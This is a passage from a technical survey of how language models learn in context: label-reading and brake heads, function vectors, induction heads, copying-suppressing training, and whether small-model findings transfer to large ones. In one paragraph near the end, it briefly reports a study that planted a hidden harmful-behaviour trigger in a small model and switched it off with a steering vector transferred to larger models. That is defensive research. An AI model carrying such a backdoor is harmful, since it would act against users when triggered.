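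Most of the evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a sentence, the labels or the query. Gao and Gao patch activations between the two prompts and measure the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

Copying the keys and values at the changed tokens in every layer reproduces the full difference between two prompts. However, this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because it gives all the other tokens exactly the inputs they would have had. Gao and Gao therefore rely on narrower tests. In the eight readers that distinguish the classes most sharply, they copied only the keys or only the values at the label tokens:

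| Difference between the prompts | Copying the values | Copying the keys |
|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" exchanged everywhere | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced with one of the other class | +0.10 | −0.55 |

A negative number means the answer moved towards the other label, which is the expected direction for both changes. So the readers get the label from the values and the class from the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, which suggests that the class matters rather than the exact wording.

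Gao and Gao also removed groups of heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They chose each group on one set of prompts, tested it on a fresh set, and compared it with random heads from the same layers:

| Heads removed from Qwen3-4B | Change in margin | Random heads removed instead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |

No single reader is essential. Removing any one had an effect of at most 0.09 nats, and no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin, but when Gao and Gao removed the other 17, even quadrupling the three recovered only part of the loss. A search for one responsible head would have missed this circuit. The circuit also differs from those found by hand in small attention-only models, where a single head often performs a whole step.

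The readers favour recent labels, and without the brakes Qwen3-4B tends to give whichever label came last. The brakes correct for this order effect only on average. Reordering the examples still shifted the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, which fits the order sensitivity that Shen and colleagues found in LLaMA.

### How much the named heads account for

Gao and Gao tested whether the named heads are sufficient by keeping those 79 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads and replacing the outputs of the others with their outputs on a different prompt. The margin fell from 0.55 to 0.27 nats for labels like "foo" and from 1.14 to 0.67 nats for rare invented words. When they kept random heads instead, it fell to about zero. Gao and Gao summarise the remaining share of the margin as about 60%, but it ranges from 49% to 77% depending on the labels and on whether they replace the other heads'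 outputs with averages or with values from another prompt.

Adding 110 heads found in a later search raised the margin to more than twice that of the intact model, because many of the heads outside the set normally lower the margin. The 189 heads are therefore enough to do the task, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour accurately. The test also replaces heads only at the final arrow, so the earlier stage, which stores classes at the labels, runs normally. Evidence for that stage has to come from the paired prompts.

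When labels already have a meaning, the model uses that meaning as well as the examples. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B prompts about animals and food with the labels "animal" and "food", and similar prompts for three other pairs of classes. The average margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 nats with the labels swapped. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87 nats, is the effect of the examples, and half the difference, 2.52 nats, is the effect of the labels' meanings. Most of the effect of meaning arises outside the circuit, so much of a language model's few-shot accuracy on ordinary tasks may come from something other than this lookup.

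One numerical prediction failed on longer prompts. Gao and Gao fitted the attention formula above to each head on prompts with 12 examples. The fitted formula also worked for prompts with one example per class, but with 18 examples it overestimated the attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads. Each reader seems to divide a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are. For example, one reader's attention to them totaled 18% when there were six and 19% when there were nine.

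### What differed between the three models

All three models stored the label and class at the label tokens, and all three had groups of readers and brakes. Gao and Gao also found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They count a link as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction and the control does not, even if the effects differ in size.

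Several details did not replicate:

- The two heads that write the new sentence's class are specific to Qwen3-4B. The other two models spread this work over many heads.
- Llama's gate is much weaker. When no label repeats, Llama still gives one of the labels on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen.
- Removing the repetition detectors weakened the gate signal in all three models. But in SmolLM3 the margin rose by 0.90 nats, and Gao and Gao consider the link to behaviour established only in Qwen.
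- In Qwen and SmolLM3, later heads pass on part of what the readers copy. In Llama, the readers seem to affect the output without this relay.

The algorithm is thus more consistent across models than the circuit. However, Gao and Gao did not run every test on every model. For example, they did not check in Llama whether the gate mainly lowers attention to the first token.

### Rebuilding the circuit in a small model

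Gao and Gao then built the circuit by hand in a transformer with three attention layers and no feedforward blocks. In the first layer, writers store the class of each sentence and a repetition detector marks repeated labels. The second layer collects these marks into a gate signal, and readers in the third layer read the labels. Removing the writers reduced the margin to zero. Removing the repetition detector moved 54% of the readers' attention to the first token, and restoring the gate signal by hand brought the margin back.

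This shows that the parts are sufficient and suggests roughly how much depth they need. In this design, the lookup alone would take two layers, since the readers need only what the first layer stores. The gate adds a third layer, so a researcher who studied only two-layer models of this kind would not have found it.

To see what training produces, they trained a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the language models. Its vocabulary had 48 words, each belonging to two of eight classes. A "sentence" was three words with exactly one class in common. Each prompt had two to six examples, with labels drawn anew from a list of 32.

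The small model learned the task abruptly, after 8,000 to 30,000 training steps depending on the run. It stored information at the label tokens, and replacing that information changed the margin by 7 to 11 nats. It had only one or two readers, in the last layer. Gao and Gao think a model this small does not need more, because a single head can change its output enough. They report no brake heads in it.

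Gao and Gao first trained six models, three on a mixture of prompts with and without repeated labels and three on repeated labels only. All six did equally well on both kinds of prompt, and none had a usable gate signal. Copying the label of a matching example was always right in this training data, so a gate would not have lowered the loss.

They then changed the data so that copying failed whenever no label repeated. In those prompts, the correct answer was a random label that had not appeared. Four of five models learned the task, and all four developed a gate:

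| Training data | Margin with repeated labels | Margin without repeated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copying always right | 8.8 to 10.7 | 8.8 to 10.7 |
| Copying wrong unless labels repeat | 8.7 to 9.1 | 1.8 to 2.3 |

Adding or subtracting the gate signal changed the answers by different amounts in different models, and no model responded fully in both directions. In one model, subtracting the signal lowered the margin with repeated labels from 9.1 to 0.7 nats, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 7.0. In another, adding the signal raised the margin without repeated labels from 2.0 to 4.0 nats.

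These experiments are good evidence that the training data determine whether a small model develops a gate. As with the small models trained on addition, the part was missing because of the training, not the architecture. Gao and Gao suggest that language models have a gate for a similar reason, since most text contains no list of labelled examples to copy from. This is plausible, but they have not tested it by changing a language model's pretraining data.

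The small model is less informative about the course of training. After 42 billion tokens of training, the language model OLMo-2 7B already copied repeated labels and tended to withhold a label when none repeated. Retrieval by class appeared later, by 630 billion tokens. The 1B version never learned it, even after 4 trillion tokens. A model trained only on the task has no obvious counterpart to this long delay.

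### How examples add up in a function vector

In the labelling task, the answer is always one of the words in the prompt, but in tasks such as naming a country's capital, the model has to produce a word that the prompt does not contain. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how examples combine in such tasks. They extract a separate function vector from each prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts.

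To isolate the contribution of example $i$, they let the last token attend only to that example and the new input, and call the resulting vector $v_i$. They then fit

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,v_i$$

where $v$ is the function vector of the whole prompt. The weights $w_i$ depend on an example's position and are the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.925. When Wang and colleagues inserted the fitted sum into prompts without examples, it produced most of the accuracy of the original function vector.

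Some of this additivity follows from how attention works, since each head outputs a weighted sum over tokens. The less obvious result is that one set of weights works for many heads and prompts. Examples also contribute additively in one layer of linear attention, so this part of the theory holds approximately in a language model.

The one-layer rule for weighting examples does not hold in pretrained language models. In the one-layer formula, an example gets more weight if its input resembles the new input. Wang and colleagues find that the heads behind function vectors instead give more weight to examples that make the task clear. For instance, "put → put" could illustrate either the past tense or copying, while "walk → walked" fits only the past tense.

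Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts in which about a third of the examples were unambiguous. On a past-tense task with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the attention that went to examples. When the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% expected if all ten received equal attention. On some other tasks, the heads gave more attention to unambiguous examples even when the examples could not attend to one another. A single layer cannot adjust its attention weights based on the other examples, because it computes each key before any example has attended to another.

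Wang and colleagues then took the queries and keys from one version of the run and the values from the other. Information from other examples improved the function vector more consistently when it entered through the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, than through the values. On prompts without ambiguous examples, this information mainly reduced the preference for recent examples, a bias that the brakes correct in Gao and Gao's circuit.

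Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies over whether attention depends on the new input. Choosing between "foo" and "bar" requires finding examples of the same class as the new sentence. Naming the capital of Peru requires recognising that the task is to name capitals, and an example about Chile is no more useful for that than one about Norway. Some tasks of the second kind are exceptions. In one about capitalisation, replacing the new input disrupted the choice of examples more than replacing the examples did.

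Gao and Gao conclude that their circuit contains no step that resembles fitting a rule or following a gradient. But a lookup and a single gradient step can be the same calculation, as Wang and colleagues also note for the one-layer formula. Suppose food and "foo" are 1, and praise and "bar" are −1. The four examples in the table of sentences are then the (class, label) pairs (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). One gradient step of size 1 from zero gives a weight of 1, so the prediction for the new food sentence is 1, or "foo". Linear attention gets the same result by averaging the labels, weighting each by how well its example's class matches the new sentence's class.

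The circuit is therefore better evidence against repeated gradient steps than against a single one. A second step would need the errors that remain on the examples after the first, and Gao and Gao found no heads that compute them. The circuit's readers also use softmax, and its gate and brakes have no counterpart in the one-layer formula.

Wang and colleagues propose a different simple model for function vectors, with softmax attention, nonlinear feedforward blocks and a finite set of possible tasks. They prove that it can combine the examples additively while giving more weight to the informative ones, whatever the new input is. A theoretical model can reproduce this behaviour of language models if it includes the components that linear regression theory usually leaves out and chooses among distinct tasks instead of performing regression.

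## Induction heads in small and large language models

Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers first found them in two-layer models, then proposed them as the main source of in-context learning in transformers of every size. Evidence from larger models supports this proposal for tasks that involve copying and for the difference in loss between early and late tokens, but much less for few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt.

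### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, ranging from a single layer without feedforward blocks to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within the first few billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period as the rise.

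Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested one themselves: at this point the model may be learning to combine layers at all, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible at once. A stronger test is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or an average value to see what the model loses. In small attention-only models, ablations showed that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated their own evidence accordingly:

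| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Feedforward blocks make ablations harder to interpret. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions roughly add up, so removing a head shows how much it contributes. With feedforward blocks, a later block may transform a head's output, so the effect of removing the head no longer measures that head's contribution.

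*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head from Pythia-70M, the smallest in a family of open language models, lowered a copying score by 1.41. Removing the feedforward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The second intervention is cruder, since a feedforward block acts on every token and does many things besides copying, but the result still suggests that attention is only part of what copying requires in a model of this kind.

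For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. Some heads in their 40-layer model passed the test for induction heads on repeated random tokens but also did more abstract work. As the model read a German sentence, one head attended to the point in the matching English and French text where the next word would come. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. These heads match by meaning or category, as do the reader heads that Gao and Gao later found. Olsson and colleagues proposed that such approximate copying accounts for most in-context learning in large models, but its share cannot be determined from a few selected heads.

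The circuit can also differ between models. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, rather than storing each token's predecessor. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one. Both versions produce the same behaviour on repeated tokens.

### Two types of attention head

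Yin and Steinhardt tested the claim on few-shot tasks in 12 models with 6 to 48 layers and 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown in the prompt, and scored every head on each role.

Yin and Steinhardt compute a head's induction score by giving the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token in the second half, they measure how much of the head's attention goes to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. They average this over 1,000 sequences, and a perfect induction head would score 1.

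A head's function-vector score is how much restoring its average output raises the probability of the right answer in Todd and colleagues' test with shuffled answers. For instance, if the probability of "Cairo" rises from 10% to 14%, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score, which is about 20 heads per group in a model with 1,024. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head had a similarly high function-vector score. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore remove some heads that also carry information about the task.

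To separate the two roles, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they spared any that were among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average output.

Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when the experiment spared function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did no more damage than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially even when the experiment spared induction heads. The gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the effects were similar, so conclusions from very small models about the relative importance of the two types do not hold in larger ones.

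The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Although Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, one would still expect a score based on few-shot tasks to be better at finding the heads that matter for such tasks.

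Exclusion also leaves open what the shared heads do, since a head with high scores for both roles might matter because of either. The experiment shows that larger models can do few-shot learning without the induction heads that have no strong function-vector role, but it does not show that copying plays no part.

### What the two measures reward

The same ablations had a different effect on the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads.

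The opening of *Harry Potter*, an example from Olsson and colleagues, helps explain the contrast. Once induction heads have formed, the model predicts the last part of "Dursleys" much better, because the same sequence of tokens has already occurred. It gets worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" until then.

A text contains many more repeated token pairs by its 500th token than by its 50th. Suppose a third of the tokens around position 500 complete a pair that has occurred before, and almost none do around position 50. If copying lowers the loss on those tokens by 1.2 nats, then copying alone makes the average loss about 0.4 nats lower around position 500 than around position 50. But copying does not help with a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because the answer, "Cairo", does not appear in it.

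The token-loss difference also leaves out everything a model learns from the first 50 tokens. A prompt with ten countries and their capitals may be only about 50 tokens long, so the measurement would start after the model had read all the examples. Olsson and colleagues found a difference of about 0.4 nats in both small and large models, although large models predict better at every position. Most of the large models' advantage arose within the first ten tokens.

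A model can get a larger token-loss difference by predicting badly at the start of the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with a looped one that runs eight of its layers twice. The looped model had the larger token-loss difference but predicted worse than the ordinary model at the end of the text.

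Much of the disagreement between Olsson et al. and Yin and Steinhardt therefore comes from the choice of measure. Yin and Steinhardt also conclude this, and consider the choice of measure more important than the shared heads or the difference in model size.

### Training a model not to copy

Ablating induction heads after training cannot reveal whether a model needed them earlier to develop other abilities. Yin and Steinhardt found some evidence that models do. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that copying helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

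Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a training method called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already present in the context. In "Mr Dursley met Mr Dursley", it ignores the loss on the second "Dursley" because "Mr Dursley" has occurred before, but it keeps the loss on the second "Mr" because "met Mr" is new. The model still reads the tokens whose loss is ignored, but it isn't trained to predict them.

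Şahin and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models, an ordinary one and a HAPAX one, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX masked 31.7% of these tokens. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

A third model was trained with as many masked tokens as the HAPAX model, but in random positions. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The drop in copying accuracy therefore came from which tokens HAPAX masked, not how many.

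The HAPAX model also had far fewer induction heads. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded an induction score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads, six made the token they attended to less likely.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of selecting one from the input. Each prompt had five examples. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can do fairly well by repeating a label it has seen. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which none of the examples had the same answer as the query. The table gives the accuracy in both versions:

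| Type of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
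| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one in the standard version and better when the prompt did not contain the answer. The second comparison probably exaggerates its advantage. The sentiment task has only two labels, so if the right answer is "positive" and the examples may not include it, all five examples are labeled "negative", which suggests the wrong answer. A model that avoids repeating labels therefore has an advantage even if it understands the task no better. Between the two versions of this task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

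Word-form and translation tasks provide cleaner evidence because almost every word has its own answer, so excluding the answer changes very little. The HAPAX model did better in both versions of these tasks. For example, it was 78.2% accurate at forming the past tense, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model.

HAPAX clearly reduced accuracy on tasks that require copying. The ordinary model was 94.9% accurate at giving the first of three listed words, while the HAPAX model was 19.1% accurate.

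Şahin and colleagues also found that the abrupt rise in the token-loss difference occurred in the ordinary model but not in the HAPAX model, whose score got worse during training. When they measured the difference only on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the rise disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to mark the start of copying, not of in-context learning in general.

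### Were induction heads a stepping stone?

Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them lowered its accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that such heads can develop only out of strong induction heads, in which case the HAPAX model should have learned few-shot tasks late or not at all. In two additional training runs, the HAPAX and ordinary models both stayed below 3% on tasks with the answer excluded until about step 3,000, and then improved together. The ordinary models' token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600.

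However, HAPAX did not eliminate induction heads, and the weak ones that remained may have been enough as a starting point. They remain partly because earlier heads still store each token's predecessor, which is useful for other purposes, such as assembling words from their parts. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer containing such a head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. This raised the highest induction score in the later, still random layers from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded became strong induction heads after training.

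A stricter version of HAPAX also masked tokens that completed a pair merely similar to an earlier one, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Accuracy fell to 10.9% on the standard version of the 34 tasks and 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the ordinary model's. Approximate copying might contribute more to few-shot learning than exact copying does, or the model may have had too little left to learn from. The control with random masking matched only the milder version of HAPAX, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

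Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads in two ways, and both failures show how strongly training on ordinary text favours copying. When they penalised the heads' attention pattern during training, the pattern weakened, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset any head whose induction score got too high, a model with 160 million parameters ended up with three times as many strong induction heads as usual. If the training data reward copying, a model can apparently learn to do it with several different circuits, so copying is a safer thing to look for in a new model than any particular circuit.

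The main HAPAX comparison uses one run of each kind. Two additional runs used different hardware and number formats, so they are less exact replications, but they showed the same patterns. Şahin and colleagues also trained models with 2.8 billion parameters. The HAPAX model again copied less than the ordinary model, and its accuracy on the 34 tasks was 25.2%, compared with 23.0%. These low accuracies limit what we can conclude from the experiments about more capable models, which may learn tasks from examples in other ways.

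### Adding text to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. Their method, Bi-Induct, adds snippets to the training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens. In other versions, the second half runs backwards, or the direction varies at random. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts. This share fell steadily to zero, averaging one snippet per four texts. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation with and without snippets.

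In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier and in slightly more heads. The snippets did not reliably improve few-shot results. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best models trained with snippets averaged 22.5%, 23.9% and 24.3% at the three sizes, while those trained on natural text alone averaged 22.7%, 23.6% and 24.2%. With scores this low, a modest benefit would probably not have shown up. On 19 simpler tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the snippets made little difference at the two smaller sizes, and at a billion parameters the model trained only on natural text did best.

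Sabry and Belz conclude that making a circuit more visible does not make the model depend on it. The two smaller models support this, but it is less clear that the largest does. At that size, the natural-text model had higher early peaks in its induction scores, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with six in the best version with snippets. The model with more induction activity also did better on the simple tasks, as one would expect if induction heads helped.

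Their ablations show how much each model depended on these heads. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks after the removal of the strongest induction heads or the same number of random heads:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Forward snippets: induction heads removed | Forward snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
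| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text depended most on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets lead a model to develop several heads that can copy, so others can take over when some are missing. If so, a head's strong induction score is a poor guide to how much the model depends on that head.

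These ablations are the best evidence from Bi-Induct that induction heads matter for few-shot accuracy, but they have weaknesses. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal. Some of their tasks, such as choosing a word from a list, include the answer in the prompt, so they reward copying directly. They describe the removed heads as the top 2% in each layer, but with 12 to 24 heads per layer, 2% is less than one head. Removing at least one per layer means removing 4% to 8% of all heads, including some from layers without real induction heads. Removing random heads from the smallest model raised accuracy by 17%, so the measurements at that size must be noisy.

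### Where larger models still need induction heads

Larger models depend heavily on induction heads to continue a pattern in the prompt. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using sequences in which simple copying is not enough. They put eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence.

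With three tokens, the orders might be A B C, B C A and C B A. C is followed by A in the second order and by B in the third. A basic induction head at C would find both continuations, and the model has to use the preceding tokens to determine which one applies.

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from the prompt. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest stayed above chance but became far less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads had a small effect. This is strong evidence that pretrained models need induction heads for this kind of prediction, even though their layers also contain feedforward blocks and many other heads.

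In the experiments, additional layers also made some induction heads more selective. Induction heads in earlier layers attended to all the tokens that had previously followed the current one. As the sequence went on, some in later layers learned to attend only to those from the matching order. These later heads relied on other heads that passed forward information about preceding tokens. When Saanum and colleagues removed one of those other heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still found earlier continuations but almost completely lost its ability to select the right ones.

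The same heads seem to be useful in ordinary text. In one prompt, the writer visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, then visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate Bridge. The last sentence says that after seeing the Alamo, the writer realised how much they liked "San", and the prompt stops there. A later induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally. A two-layer model would have revealed the basic match-and-copy rule, but probably not how a deeper model makes it depend on context.

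The answer to each of these tests is in the prompt, so the test results are compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt. Saanum and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their circuit could learn more abstract relationships.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed a small number of induction heads from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

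Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. This is plausible, because induction heads also looked important in their own ablations until they excluded the shared heads, but they did not test these two models. Crosbie and Shutova also ran a more selective experiment that blocked only the attention pattern used for induction, and the results again supported a role for the induction mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt's objection applies less to this experiment because blocking a pattern leaves the rest of a head intact, although a function-vector head may need to attend to some of the same tokens.

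*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) falls between these two positions. It removes up to ten induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B and finds that they help produce the model's answers when the query contains a repetitive pattern. On tasks that depend on meaning, the model can apparently compensate for losing some of them.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it got its depth. Kapl and colleagues trained three models, each applying 36 layers, on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary model, one was looped, and one started with four layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance and late-token prediction more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads also remained important.

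In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that were already strong when the model was shallow. In this case, the training procedure copied a circuit directly from a small model into a deep one. Current models such as GLM-5.4 also use looping, and Yin and Steinhardt's results for ordinary transformers may underestimate the role of induction heads in looped models.

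### Which version of the claim holds

Induction heads drive copying in both small and larger models, and copying accounts for much of the token-loss difference. Removing the heads stops Qwen2.5 models from continuing patterns, and removing the incentive to copy prevents the abrupt rise in the token-loss difference in models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. This version of the original claim therefore holds in larger models. The behaviour and general algorithm transfer, but the exact circuit can vary.

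The broader claim that induction heads produce most few-shot learning does not hold for tasks whose answers are missing from the prompt. This is only partly a case of small-model findings failing to transfer, because the ablations in small attention-only models measured the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt provide better evidence of a real change with size, since induction heads and function vector heads were about equally important in their smallest model but not in larger ones.

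It is still uncertain whether models need some induction ability to develop function-vector heads. HAPAX makes it unlikely that they need many strong induction heads or an abrupt transition, but no experiment here removed the ability completely.

These conclusions all come from fairly small models and few training runs. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations with exclusion stop at 7 billion parameters, the HAPAX experiments at 2.8 billion and the Bi-Induct experiments at 1 billion. Within that range, few-shot accuracy depended less on induction heads as models got larger. Crosbie and Shutova's results at 8 and 20 billion parameters are a reason not to assume that this trend continues in larger models without repeating the ablations there.

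## Designing a test of transfer

The ablations of induction heads cover models only up to 20 billion parameters, and nobody has run experiments in deeper models to match many of the theorems about one-layer transformers. Anyone planning such an experiment first has to judge how far results from small models apply to large ones, decide what would count as the same finding in both, and find a fair way to compare models that differ in more than depth.

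### Arguments for and against extrapolating

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that results from small models usually carry over to larger ones. They reason that internal representations become more alike as models grow, so a direction with some meaning in one model should have a counterpart in another. They add that capabilities improve smoothly with size, which makes a sudden change in how models work less likely. They want the law to require developers of the largest AI models to release small "analog" versions, with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters, for outside researchers to study instead.

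The direct evidence for analog models comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that switched it off. They then used a learned mapping between models to translate the vector for two larger models, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. Learning this mapping required access to both the small and large models, which makes the task easier than predicting what a larger model does from a small one alone. Unlike a one-layer model trained on random numbers, an analog model also shares the large model's training data and architecture family.

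The argument from converging representations has since weakened. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this favours deep models, because the best of many scores is high by chance. With $M$ pairs of layers, the inflation can grow as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Comparing a one-layer model with a 32-layer model involves 32 pairs, and comparing two 32-layer models involves 1,024, so the bound on the inflation is 1.4 times as large for the two deep models.

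Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models. They estimated the level of similarity expected by chance by shuffling which inputs correspond, and counted only similarity above it. This correction reduced the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. It barely changed agreement about which inputs are close neighbours. Some convergence is therefore real, but it is a weak basis for expecting two models to share an algorithm.

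In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably as models grew on only 18. On one task, performance improved smoothly in one research group's models but rose and fell in another's. The underlying mechanism can also change even when performance improves smoothly. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, for example, few-shot learning depended less on induction heads as size increased.

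A large model may also have parts that a small one lacks. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on prompts such as "cat dog dog, sun hat". The next word should be "hat" because the first three words follow the pattern ABB. If they were "cat dog cat", it should be "sun". Large language models solve similar tasks with three types of attention head. The first turns words into roles (A or B), the second works out which role comes next, and the third turns that role back into a word. The small models developed only the first type and did the rest by rotating vectors in the residual stream. Li and Webb suspect that the other two types didn't develop because the training data had too few rules, so the models' size may not be the reason.

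The same experiments show that models with equal accuracy can use different mechanisms, so comparing accuracy alone can miss the difference. Li and Webb replaced the role stored at the third word with the average for the other pattern and counted how often the answer switched. When models first reached 95% accuracy, the answer switched in nearly all cases if the vocabulary had at least 500 words, but in only 5% if it had 100. With much more training, the rate for the 100-word vocabulary rose sharply.

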